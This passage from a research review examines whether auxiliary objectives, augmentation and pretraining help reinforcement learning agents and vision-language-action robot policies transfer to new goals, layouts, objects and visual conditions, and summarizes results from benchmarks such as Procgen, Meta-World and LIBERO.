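The researchers then left the reward where it was and scrambled the connections between cells. Agents with the predictive objective relearned more slowly than agents with only the contrastive term. The gap was larger when the agents had taken fewer random actions in training, because their predictions described a narrower set of routes. Predictive features store how the environment is connected, which helps when only the goal moves but misleads the agent when the connections change.

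### When predictions depend on the old goal

Predicting further ahead doesn't always help. For example, successor features did poorly with ReLU units. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues' successor features predicted the future under the agent's current best policy for the original goal, whereas Fang and Stachenfeld's agents learned mostly from random movement, so their predictions described the grid as a whole. This difference can't be the full explanation, because the same successor features were the best objective for sparse units.

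*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) moved a goal through the four corners of a grid and concluded that the learned features don't transfer between optimal policies. It suggests that earlier successes involved reward changes too small to alter the best route much.

Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, tried to make the predictions depend less on the old goal. Their agents could choose single moves or "options", which are sequences of moves that run until the agent reaches a particular kind of place. A new goal changes many individual moves but often leaves larger steps, such as going through a doorway, unchanged. The hierarchical version therefore predicts where the agent will be over whole options instead of move by move.

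The agents first learned to reach a goal 10 steps from the start of a four-room grid, then another goal 18 steps away. They relearned faster with either kind of prediction than with a plain label for each cell, but the hierarchical version helped significantly more over 20 runs. Its features also changed less between the two goals. Every agent had the same options, so access to them alone doesn't explain the difference. The grids were small, with a separate entry for each cell, and Yu and Lengyel leave deep networks to future work.

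When an agent learns from images, the choice of additional loss matters again. In *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on alternating pairs of tasks in 2D and 3D rooms, changing the reward's location, the environment's dynamics or both. The agent learned successor features through its value loss, and a reward prediction loss trained only the weights that describe the current task. It earned more reward than DQN, especially on later tasks. Adding a reconstruction loss to keep the features from collapsing could slow learning. The whole network kept training throughout, so the result applies to continued learning rather than the reuse of frozen features.

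### Contrastive learning and imitation

Contrastive learning can also provide an agent's value estimate, as well as assist a reward loss. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained one encoder on states and actions and another on goals. Training made the features of each state and action more similar to those of states that came later in the same episode, and less similar to those of random states. The similarity between a state and action's features and a goal's features then indicates how likely the action is to lead to that goal, so it can serve as a value estimate.

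To test transfer, the researchers trained agents on three robot tasks from images for a million steps, then used the features as the starting point for new agents. The results varied:

- For pushing an object with a Fetch robot arm, pretraining made little difference.
- For pushing with a Sawyer arm, features from the same task helped most, and features from moving an object between bins helped a little.
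- For the bin task, the hardest of the three, features from either the bin task or the Fetch task sped up learning.

Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that transfer is "sometimes useful". The tasks differed in appearance and sometimes in the robot itself, which is a broader change than moving the goal. The encoders also kept learning, so pretraining may have given them a good starting point without producing features that would have worked unchanged.

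A later experiment, in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), did freeze contrastive encoders, then trained a new policy on them for 25 million steps in a maze. The success rate was 23.0%, compared with 22.3% when one of the two encoders continued to learn. The frozen features were evidently good enough to train a new policy on, but this was a single run, and the task stayed the same.

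Imitation can compete with all of these objectives when good examples exist. In *Understanding Representations Pretrained with Auxiliary Losses for Embodied Agent Planning*, Li and Weihs (2023) pretrained agents on recordings of an expert exploring about 9,500 simulated houses. The objectives included predicting the next observation, predicting the action between two observations, estimating the time between frames, and contrastive prediction. They also tested plain imitation, in which the agent learns to predict the expert's next action. They then froze the pretrained layers and trained the rest of the network on two new tasks, finding a named object and returning to a starting point.

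Plain imitation transferred best to both tasks, even though the expert had been exploring rather than heading for a goal. In pretraining, imitation predicted 75.6% of the expert's actions, less than a method that also saw the next observation (86.7%) or one that saw a stretch of the future (89.4%). Seeing the future probably made the expert's actions easier to guess, so those agents had less need to learn how to choose a route.

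Small changes to an objective also mattered. When Li and Weihs changed how agents estimated the time between frames, accuracy on the return task rose from 45.8% to 55.3%. However, agents also learned the new tasks by imitation, and were scored on how well they predicted an expert's next three actions. This may have favoured imitation in pretraining, and Li and Weihs caution that the ranking could change if agents had to learn by acting. They also expect imitation to be much less useful without high-quality examples.

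### Faster relearning and zero-shot success

The frozen-encoder experiments measure how quickly an agent relearns. They couldn't have measured zero-shot success in the hidden-goal mazes, because no auxiliary objective lets the agent see where the new goal is.

Zero-shot success requires some information about the new goal at test time and a policy that can use it. One family of methods first learns features φ from experience without rewards, along with policies for many possible tasks. As with successor features, a list of weights w describes each task. At test time, the agent receives a small sample of states labelled with their new rewards and finds the weights that fit them best:

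w = argmin E[(R(s) − φ(s) · w)²]

It then follows the policy for those weights, without training the network further. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one such method reached about 80% of the performance of leading agents trained fully on each task. *SUAF* (2026) similarly learns features without rewards, and its tests then change only the reward or the goal, while a maze's walls and dynamics stay the same.

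Besides having different features from an ordinary agent with an auxiliary loss, these methods learn from broad exploration and train their policies on many possible tasks, with the task as an input. An encoder trained with an auxiliary loss and the reward for a single goal may speed up learning a new goal, but the policy still has no input for specifying that goal.

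## Do auxiliary objectives help with new layouts, objects and appearances?

Auxiliary objectives sometimes help agents handle new layouts and appearances without further training. Reconstruction, contrastive learning and self-prediction all raised scores on new levels of familiar games, but they barely helped agents that had trained on only ten levels. When an object changed, agents did best if their features still gave its position accurately. Reconstruction or self-prediction alone helped little with new backgrounds and lighting, where the best agents also used data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

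### New levels of familiar games

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) compared reconstruction, contrastive learning and self-prediction on Procgen. They added each separately to MuZero, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to search ahead before choosing an action. MuZero's model predicts only future rewards, values and actions, so it can discard any part of the image that doesn't help with those predictions.

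The reconstruction loss included a penalty for the worst-reconstructed pixel, to keep the decoder from leaving out small details. The contrastive objective trained the model to identify which later observation could have followed the current one. None of the three objectives used image augmentation.

The agents trained on 500 levels of each of the 16 games for 30 million frames, then played new levels with no further training. Scores range from 0, the lowest possible in a game, to 1, the highest.

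| Agent | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with the same network | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with the contrastive objective | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

The second agent in the table learned a model but did not plan with it. Its gain over plain Q-learning therefore suggests that learning to predict rewards and values several steps ahead is enough to improve the features.

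The auxiliary losses sped up training, and among agents that scored equally well on the training levels, those with an auxiliary loss generally did better on new ones. An auxiliary loss barely improved MuZero's test score with ten training levels, but improved it substantially with 100 or more. The agent can only learn from an auxiliary loss what the training images contain, and ten levels contain few arrangements of walls and enemies.

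To see what reconstruction had changed, Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder on plain MuZero's features, without letting the decoder's training alter those features. In the game Chaser, the decoder could locate the player precisely at the current step but not five steps ahead. With the reconstruction loss, the model could also predict the player's later positions. The researchers suggest that learning everything a task requires from reward alone is hard in practice when levels vary a lot, although reward should be enough in principle. They made this comparison in only two games.

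Procgen changes layouts and backgrounds together, so these scores don't show how much of the gain comes from handling new layouts better. The training and test levels also came from the same generator, so a shortcut such as running right in CoinRun would still have worked on the test levels.

### New tasks for the same robot arm

The benefit largely disappeared when the reward changed. Anand and colleagues also used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained agents from images on 10 or 45 of the tasks and tested them on other tasks, first with no further training (zero-shot) and then after 10 million steps of relearning. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

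| Training tasks | Test | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Zero-shot | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 | After relearning | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Zero-shot | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 45 | After relearning | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made almost no difference zero-shot. Agents that used it had slightly higher success rates at the end of relearning, but over the whole relearning period they did no better than plain MuZero. The other auxiliary losses didn't help, and some may have hurt. Pretrained agents did relearn faster than agents that started from scratch.

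This is partly the hidden-goal problem again, since an image of the arm and an object doesn't fully specify which outcome earns the reward. Anand and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be the exploration needed to discover that outcome, rather than the model. They also note that the model had learned from data biased towards the training tasks and that the agent could remember only 15 frames.

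### Finding objects in unfamiliar homes

A harder test of layout is to put an agent in a home it has never seen and ask it to find an object, such as a chair. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, trained agents on this task in 3D scans of real buildings. The agent has a camera, a depth sensor and a record of its position relative to the start. To succeed, it must stop within 500 steps, less than a metre from the right kind of object and at a point from which it could see the object.

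The researchers gave the agent six auxiliary tasks. In three, the agent predicted features of its later observations. In two, it inferred its actions from its observations before and after them. In the last, it predicted how much new ground it would cover. Each task trained its own memory module.

The best version found its target in 24.5% of the official test episodes, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier system and 6.2% for an ordinary agent trained on reward alone. These were zero-shot tests in new homes, although the researchers had adapted the agent to its image-labelling system beforehand. However, the new agent also received a reward for exploring and an input that stated what fraction of the image the target filled. To separate these contributions, the researchers removed some of the parts one at a time and tested the agents on a different set of new homes:

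| Version | Success in new homes |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 34.4% |
| Without one of the two action-prediction tasks | 34.1% |
| Without the other action-prediction task | 33.7% |
| Without predicting new ground covered | 32.4% |
| Without the input for how much of the target is visible | 20.3% |

The margin of error was about two percentage points, so each of the three tasks made at most a small difference. The visibility input mattered much more. The researchers didn't remove all six tasks together, so their combined effect is unknown. If the agent learns similar things from several tasks, removing any one of them would reduce performance only slightly, even if the group were important.

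Layout may not have been the main difficulty either, since most of the avoidable failures in a smaller test came from errors in recognising objects. The agent relied on a separate network to label objects in the image. When the researchers replaced these labels with correct ones, the success rate of an agent that could also tilt its camera rose from 30.8% to 58.0% in new homes. With correct labels, it did about as well in new homes as in its training homes, where it succeeded 56.0% of the time.

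### Learning to see before learning to act

An auxiliary loss usually trains the encoder at the same time as the reward loss. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) instead trained the encoder first and then froze it. It aimed to learn a disentangled representation, in which separate features describe separate properties, such as the colour of a room and the type of object in it. An agent that has learned to pick up oranges in blue rooms could then ignore the room-colour feature and pick up oranges in red rooms too.

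The encoder is part of a β-VAE, a type of autoencoder that maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image x from the features z. The KL term measures how far the features' distribution for a given image is from a fixed standard distribution, so it penalizes storing information in the features. Raising β above 1 encourages the network to describe the image with fewer, more independent features.

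The KL penalty can make the encoder discard something the agent needs. Suppose that storing a small object improves the reconstruction term by 50 and adds 20 to the KL term. At β = 1, storing the object improves the overall objective, but at β = 4 the penalty is 80 and outweighs the improvement in reconstruction. In the 3D game Higgins and colleagues used, objects vanished from the reconstructions at the values of β needed for disentangling. They solved the problem by reconstructing the features of another pretrained network instead of the pixels.

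In that game, the agent earned a point for collecting a can or balloon and lost one for collecting a hat or cake. During policy training, cans and hats appeared only in green rooms, while balloons and cakes appeared in green and pink ones. The test put cans and hats in a pink room. Other tests used a robot arm that had to reach for an object. One changed the camera angles and object colours in simulation, and another moved the policy to a real arm.

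All of these tests were zero-shot. DARLA's median improvement over standard agents, across tasks and learning algorithms, was 2.7 times. It also generally beat versions with an entangled β-VAE or a plain denoising autoencoder, even though all three encoders had trained on the same images. More disentangled encoders tended to do better in the 3D game, with a correlation of 0.6.

By contrast, UNREAL, the agent with auxiliary tasks described earlier, did worse than plain A3C on the 3D game's transfer test. The comparison with DARLA isn't entirely even, because DARLA's encoder had already seen every object in every room during pretraining, including the can in the pink room that was new to its policy.

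Freezing DARLA's encoder also helped A3C transfer. When A3C kept adjusting the encoder while learning the policy, zero-shot performance became significantly worse on every task, because training on a narrow set of rewards degraded a good starting representation. The effect depended on the learning algorithm, since a DQN agent with an adjustable encoder transferred very well.

### What predicted success with a changed object

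A larger study cast doubt on disentanglement as the explanation. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 encoders of the same general family on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube. They froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on top of them, each either to touch the cube or to push it to a target. The encoders were trained on eight cube colours and the policies on four.

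With this design, some test colours were new to the policy but not to the encoder, and others were new to both. The researchers also replaced the cube with a sphere, which was also new to both, and ran some policies on a real robot. They did not retrain anything for these tests.

Many agents coped well. With a sphere in one of the training colours, every reaching policy brought the finger to within 5 cm of it on average. When the colour was also new to the encoder, almost 70% did. On the real robot, the researchers used green and blue cubes to test 50 policies whose encoders had looked promising beforehand. About 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube.

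Reaching for a sphere is much like reaching for a cube, so this change of shape barely altered the task. The failures with new block shapes described earlier suggest that it would matter more in pushing.

Träuble and colleagues then looked for properties of the encoders that predicted which agents would succeed:

| Property of the encoder | New colour for the policy only | New colour for the encoder too |
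|---|---|---|
| Accurate image reconstruction | Predicted success | Did not |
| A small network can read the cube's pose from the features | Predicted success | Weak or no link |
| The small network still works after the same kind of change | Predicted success | Predicted success more strongly |
| Disentanglement | Weak link, which disappeared after adjusting for the accuracy of the small network | No link |

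The third property resembles the earlier test for locating failures, since the researchers measured the small network's errors on cube colours it hadn't trained on. Suppose two encoders both give a position error of 0.5 cm on familiar colours, but on a new colour one gives an error of 0.6 cm and the other 4 cm. Reconstruction quality on the familiar images might not distinguish them, but a policy using the second encoder will reach for the wrong place.

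The scores also predicted success on the real robot. The test needs only a few labelled images and about a thousandth of the computation used to learn to reach for the cube. Adding noise to the encoder's training images also helped with colours absent from those images and with the move to the real robot.

Träuble and colleagues may disagree with DARLA because they analysed their results differently. More disentangled encoders often store the object's position more accurately too, and Träuble and colleagues adjusted for this, but Higgins and colleagues did not in DARLA. The tasks also differed, since DARLA's game tested new combinations of familiar objects and rooms. Neither study settles how much reconstruction helps compared with reward alone, because Träuble's team did not test agents without pretraining and DARLA's ordinary agents had not seen the pretraining images.

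### Features for entirely different games

Switching games changes the objects, layout, appearance and goal together. This is hardly a minor change, but it shows how well different kinds of features transfer. In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) pretrained a large convolutional network on 10 million steps from 50 Atari games, using the same data and network for every objective.

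They then froze the main part of the network and trained new later layers separately for each game, so all of the results measure transfer with relearning. They trained these layers either to imitate 50,000 frames of skilled play or through 50,000 steps of playing the game. The test games were the original 50, ten new games of similar types, and five with quite different rules, such as one about stacking coloured tiles.

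| What pretraining used | Examples of objectives | Same games | Similar games | Very different games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | Contrastive learning, masked reconstruction | Better than random features | Better than random features | Better than random features |
| Video | Contrastive learning across time, masked reconstruction across frames | Better than single images | Better than single images | Better than single images |
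| Video and actions | Imitation, self-prediction, inverse dynamics | Further improvement | Further improvement | Little further gain or a decline |
| Video, actions and rewards | Learning values, predicting actions from desired returns | Best | Behind video with actions | Behind video alone |

Objectives that didn't involve actions or rewards therefore helped everywhere, while objectives closer to the original tasks helped mainly on similar tasks. Using frozen features learned from video even worked slightly better than training the whole network from scratch on the small amount of new data.

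Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with three games. In Space Invaders, features trained on actions or rewards concentrated on the player's ship. They did the same in Assault, a shooting game outside the pretraining set. But this focus was of little use in Surround, where the player has to avoid trails. The evidence for this explanation comes partly from importance maps, which don't show how a network uses the areas they highlight, as the Pong example showed.

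The categories also hide differences between objectives. Masked reconstruction did well compared with other methods in games with large objects but badly in games with tiny ones, which fits the tendency of pixel losses to give little weight to small objects. Pretraining on expert play improved results on the original games but not reliably on new ones, and a mixture of good and poor play worked better for games very different from the originals. The researchers suggest that experts repeat the same patterns and so produce less varied images.

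Tests of the encoders on altered modes of the original games gave similar results to tests on the unaltered games. Features tied to the old task still helped with changes of that size, as long as the later layers could be retrained.

### New backgrounds, lighting and colours

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well agents cope with visual changes alone. The agents trained on plain images of six simulated control tasks and four robot manipulation tasks. The zero-shot tests introduced seven kinds of visual change, including new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. Each result is an average of ten training runs.

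| Agent | Main features of its training | Control tasks | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Predicts its own next features and plans with them | 599 | 40 |
| Dr. G | Older Dreamer with contrastive and inverse dynamics losses | 624 | 54 |
| DrQ-v2 | Small random shifts of the image | 626 | 41 |
| DreamerV3 | Reconstructs images | 635 | 64 |
| SVEA | Strong augmentation | 726 | 83 |
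| SRM | Strong augmentation that masks parts of the image's frequency spectrum | 752 | 92 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | Reconstruction, strong augmentation and consistency losses | 768 | 98 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | Self-prediction, strong augmentation and consistency losses | 778 | 132 |

On the control tasks, DreamerV3 did about as well as DrQ-v2 but worse than the two agents that used strong augmentation without a world model. TD-MPC2 had the lowest average of any method on both sets of tasks. Neither reconstruction nor self-prediction was enough to make an agent ignore backgrounds that had never changed in training. An encoder trained only on plain images has no examples of which parts of the image may vary.

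Park and colleagues argue that world models have an additional weakness. An unfamiliar background distorts the features, and the model feeds the distorted features back into its own predictions, so the errors grow with each step it plans ahead.

VIGOR addresses both problems. In each batch, every starting image gets a small random shift, and half also have another image laid over them. The model then predicts its own later features, as in ordinary self-prediction, but the target always comes from an image that was only shifted, even when the starting image had an overlay. A second loss keeps the features of copies of the same image with and without the overlay close together.

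The scores in the table measure performance after the change, not the drop from each agent's original level. On the manipulation tasks, most of the other agents had also learned less well than VIGOR from the plain images, so its lead isn't entirely due to robustness. Unfamiliar camera rotations, which change the geometry of the image, remained difficult.

In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (November 2026) examined how visual changes affect an encoder's features. They built a simple game in which they could change the background, add lookalikes of the player or alter the player's appearance. They identified the directions along which a trained encoder's features varied most in training, and found that most of the shift caused by a visual change lay along these directions. For new backgrounds, the ten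 most important directions accounted for 87.5% of the shift in the average features.

The change had therefore moved the features to values that the later layers had rarely met, rather than in completely new directions. This suggested a remedy without image augmentation or an auxiliary loss, which is to add noise to the features along the same directions during training:

ẑ = z + Σ pᵢσᵢεᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is a direction, σᵢ is the features' standard deviation along it in training, εᵢ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and pᵢ sets the strength of the noise. If σᵢ is 2 and a new background shifts the features by 3 along vᵢ, the shift is 1.5 standard deviations. With pᵢ = 0.9, the noise raises the total standard deviation to about 2.7, so the same shift is about 1.1 standard deviations and the policy has trained on more such values.

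In zero-shot tests, the noise raised the best average return in the simple game by up to 20%. It also improved PPO on all five Procgen games tested and another agent on two robot tasks. Noise of equal size in every direction made agents worse. The best strength and schedule differed between games, so part of the gain may reflect tuning. The advantage shrank under severe changes such as inverted colours, which did introduce new directions.

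### Does the auxiliary loss deserve the credit?

Many successful methods add both an auxiliary loss and image augmentation. *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) compared such methods with augmentation alone, using the same amount of data. The auxiliary losses included contrastive learning, reconstruction, predicting actions or rewards, and recognising whether an image had been rotated.

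On six simulated control tasks, with ten runs per method, no agent with a single auxiliary loss beat the two best agents that used only augmentation, DrQ and RAD. Of 19 approaches with auxiliary losses, 11 did not improve on a simpler baseline with augmentation, and a few did worse than an agent with no augmentation.

The researchers ran an automated search for a better combination of losses. It repeatedly adjusted the weight of each loss and the strength of the augmentation to find higher scores, training five agents with each group of settings. The best combination scored only marginally higher than RAD and still lower than DrQ, even though the search used the same six tasks as the final comparison, which should have given that combination an advantage.

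The results differed in other environments. On seven Atari games, augmentation made the base agent worse, and reconstruction was the only auxiliary loss that clearly improved it. On a real robot arm that had to reach a target, agents without augmentation did not learn an effective policy, while simple augmentation beat both contrastive learning and a combination of losses found by search. Li and colleagues conclude that no loss or augmentation works best everywhere.

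These experiments mainly measured how well agents performed on their training task after limited practice. They therefore weaken the case that auxiliary losses speed up learning, but they don't show whether such losses help when the layout, objects or appearance change. Two agents, one trained with an auxiliary loss and one without, can learn a task equally fast and still respond differently to a new background.

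*VIGOR* provides a more direct test. On two control tasks and two manipulation tasks, Park and colleagues removed its consistency losses but kept its mixture of weak and strong augmentation. The scores are again zero-shot.

| Version | Control tasks | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 823 | 238 |
| Without the loss that aligns copies of the same image | 770 | 211 |
| Without the loss that makes predictions consistent | 734 | 111 |
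| Without either | 627 | 79 |

With the same augmentation, the two losses raised the score by 31% on the control tasks and roughly tripled it on the manipulation tasks. Auxiliary objectives can therefore help with visual changes after all, at least in agents that plan with a learned model. However, both losses compare differently altered images, so they make better use of augmentation rather than replacing it. How the images were altered also mattered, since the score on the control tasks fell to 399 when the researchers altered every image strongly.

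The evidence for agents without a world model is weaker. In *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Ha and Kim (2025) trained agents on control tasks with coloured circles moving in the background, then tested them without further training on videos of driving scenes instead. Their method combines strong augmentation with losses for predicting actions and later features. It averaged 529 points across five tasks, compared with 278 for DrQ and 315 for CURL, a contrastive method with augmentation about as weak as DrQ's. Its lead could come from the stronger augmentation as well as the losses. Comparing CURL with DrQ comes closer to isolating the effect of an auxiliary loss, and CURL scored higher on only two of the five tasks, with three runs each.

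Neither auxiliary losses nor augmentation has a consistent advantage on new layouts. In the five Procgen games that Zelezetsky and colleagues used, a contrastive method called CTRL was clearly best on Heist, while RAD, which relies on augmentation alone, was among the strongest on Jumper. Those games change the scenery as well as the walls, and the two agents differ in more than their auxiliary loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an auxiliary loss on new layouts. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* remains the better evidence that an auxiliary loss can help on new levels by itself, because its agents used no augmentation, but it therefore can't show whether augmentation would have done as well.

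## Do large pretrained robot and language agents avoid the problem?

Large pretrained agents avoid only part of the problem. Pretrained robot policies handle recoloured objects and reworded instructions well, but most still fail when two objects swap places or when they are given a new task in a familiar scene. Reinforcement learning makes their movements more reliable but does not remove these failures. Auxiliary objectives have helped robots mainly with new camera angles, and have made language agents more successful in both familiar and unfamiliar rooms.

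### How these agents differ

Most of the agents discussed so far started from random weights and learned from reward. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a network already trained on large collections of images and text. Its developers then train it on recordings of robots, usually by imitation, which uses no reward. The network learns to predict the demonstrator's next movements from camera images and an instruction such as "put the wine bottle on the rack".

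Imitation learning has an ambiguity similar to the one in CoinRun. If the bottle stands in the same place in every demonstration, "reach for the bottle" and "reach for that place" predict the same movements, so both have the same training loss.

Many developers test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard test repeats the training tasks, with shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. Scores above 90% are common, but they therefore measure little more than repetition.

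### Changing one factor at a time

LIBERO-PRO alters the same tasks in five ways, by changing the objects themselves (mainly their colour, texture or size), their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task, or the surroundings. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares its own policy with the official results for others. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the four suites. The policies in it learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and were tested zero-shot.

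| Policy | Objects | Positions | Wording | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 20.8 | 95.8 | 0.8 | 52.8 |
| OpenVLA | 93.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| π0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| Leap-VLA | 90.0 | 9.5 | 85.7 | 20.4 | 45.1 |

Yang and colleagues generated the altered starting positions for their own policy, so small differences between it and the others mean little. The gap between the columns is far too large for this to explain.

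Zhou and colleagues gradually moved an object away from its usual place. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator distance units away, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. The arm tended to move to where the object had been in training, even though the object was in full view.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a different set of changes, varying the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the image noise, the wording of the instructions and the layout. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that also learned by imitation, succeeded on 97.1% of the original tasks. Its success rate was 92.4% with new backgrounds and 85.8% with new lighting, but 59.7% with new viewpoints and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. π0 fell from 94.2% on the original tasks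 to 15.8% with new viewpoints and 6.6% with new starting poses.

OpenVLA-OFT still scored 77.1% on new layouts in LIBERO-Plus, which seems to conflict with the near-zero scores on LIBERO-PRO when positions changed. But the LIBERO-Plus layout tests combine two changes, adding distracting objects and moving the target. Fei and colleagues found that several policies did almost as well with the extra objects but much worse when the target moved. The size of the move also differs between the benchmarks.

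Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reported 87.8% for a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, 2.1 points above π0.5. The policy scored 98.2% on the original tasks. Its training helped most with new starting poses, wording and noise, but new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remained a problem. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another policy without training it on the altered tasks, and its score fell from 96.75% to 80.03% over all 10,030 variants.

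### Does the policy follow the instruction?

A policy can pass a test of reworded instructions by ignoring the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite and fell sharply only on the Long suite. Zhou and colleagues replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with random letters, and the robot made nearly the same movements. It also reached for the salad dressing after they had removed it from the scene.

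The training tasks explain much of this. In the Spatial suite, each of the ten tasks starts from its own arrangement of objects, so a model can identify the task from the arrangement alone. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports tests that kept the scene fixed but changed the instruction to another task. OpenVLA-OFT ignored the instruction where the layout predicted the task. This is the same kind of shortcut as following the opponent's paddle in Pong.

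The clearest robot counterpart of goal misgeneralization comes from tests that change the target within a scene. Fei and colleagues replaced the instruction "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects present. In tests of this kind, success dropped almost to zero. The robot still moved competently, but tended to go for the original target it had learned to fetch. The policies had learned by imitation, so a wrong reward could not have been the cause.

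One LIBERO-PRO test changes the training task "put the wine bottle on the rack" to "put the wine bottle on the stove" and keeps the same scene and objects. Yang and colleagues show their policy carrying the bottle to the stove, so failure on this test isn't inevitable. But the policy's success rate on changed tasks ranged from 8.4% to 49% across the four suites.

Yang and colleagues also tried to teach their policy to stay still when an instruction named an object that wasn't there. Ordinary demonstrations always succeed, so they contain no examples of a robot correctly doing nothing. To create such examples, they paired scenes from the Goal suite with instructions from other suites, kept the pairs where an object was missing, and labelled them with the action "stay still". The robot still moved in about 41% of frames in episodes of this kind.

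They then added a training task in which the model described the scene and judged whether the instruction fitted it. The first version learned another shortcut: because all the impossible instructions came from Goal scenes and all the possible ones from other scenes, it learned to recognise Goal scenes and blocked every task in them. Adding possible instructions for Goal scenes solved this. The final version blocked 166 of 180 impossible episodes and allowed all 20 possible ones.

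The weight of this extra loss also mattered. With the blocking switched off, the policy completed 6 of 20 possible tasks when the weight was 1.0, 16 at 0.2, 19 at 0.1 and all 20 at 0.05. The tests covered only one model family and one benchmark, but they show that an auxiliary loss can teach something useful and still damage a policy that shares the same network weights.

### What reinforcement learning adds

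A policy trained by imitation is vulnerable to compounding errors. A small slip takes the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to slip again. If a task takes 50 steps and the policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each one, it finishes 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time if it can never recover, and 78% of the time if it recovers from half its slips. Reinforcement learning lets the robot practise recovering, because it learns from its own attempts.

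*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with further imitation learning. In tests outside the training conditions, reinforcement learning brought large gains in carrying out movements, moderate gains in understanding the task, and no advantage in handling visual changes. This fits the idea that practice mainly teaches agents to recover from mistakes.

Reinforcement learning on unchanged tasks does little to remove the shortcuts. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), researchers trained π0.5 by imitation and then with PPO, rewarding success on the training instructions and scenes. Its scores with swapped positions and changed tasks stayed within 4 points of their levels before PPO. A policy that goes to the usual place earns the full reward in the training scenes, so maximizing the reward doesn't require looking for the object.

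Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, measured the effect separately for several kinds of change. They started with π0.5, which could not complete any of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long suite, and trained it in two stages:

1. The model imitated a single demonstration of a task. This raised average success from 0% to 33.5%.
2. The researchers froze the model and trained a small additional network by reinforcement learning. This network received the model's features and its proposed action, and produced a corrected action. The robot lost a point at every step until it finished. Average success rose to 91.2%.

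They then tested both versions on altered tasks without further training. Not every change can be applied to every task, so the averages cover different sets of tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Imitation: familiar → changed | After reinforcement learning: familiar → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 10 | 33.5% → 34.7% | 91.2% → 90.2% |
| Colour, texture or size | 5 | 38.9% → 31.3% | 88.7% → 82.0% |
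| Two objects swap positions | 5 | 38.9% → 0% | 88.7% → 0% |
| Shape of an object | 4 | 25.8% → 6.3% | 92.5% → 29.0% |
| New category of object | 1 | 37.3% → 0% | 98.7% → 2.0% |

After reinforcement learning, the robot kept most of its skill when only the appearance or wording changed. Kowshik and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained model, since the small network added little ability to process images or text.

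The average for shape combines very different results. Success was still 90.7% with a differently shaped bowl, because the old grasp worked, but it was 20.7% with a new mug and below 3% on two tasks that involved cans of soup. The result for a new category comes from a single task, in which another object replaced a book.

When the researchers moved the objects by smaller distances, performance declined gradually instead of collapsing. They moved objects in three tasks by up to 5, 10 or 20 cm and turned them slightly. The policies they tested included one that had learned by imitating 50 demonstrations.

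| Largest movement | One demonstration | One demonstration, then reinforcement learning | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10.4% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| 10 cm | 6.4% | 35.6% | 63.3% |
| 20 cm | 2.2% | 14.2% | 24.7% |

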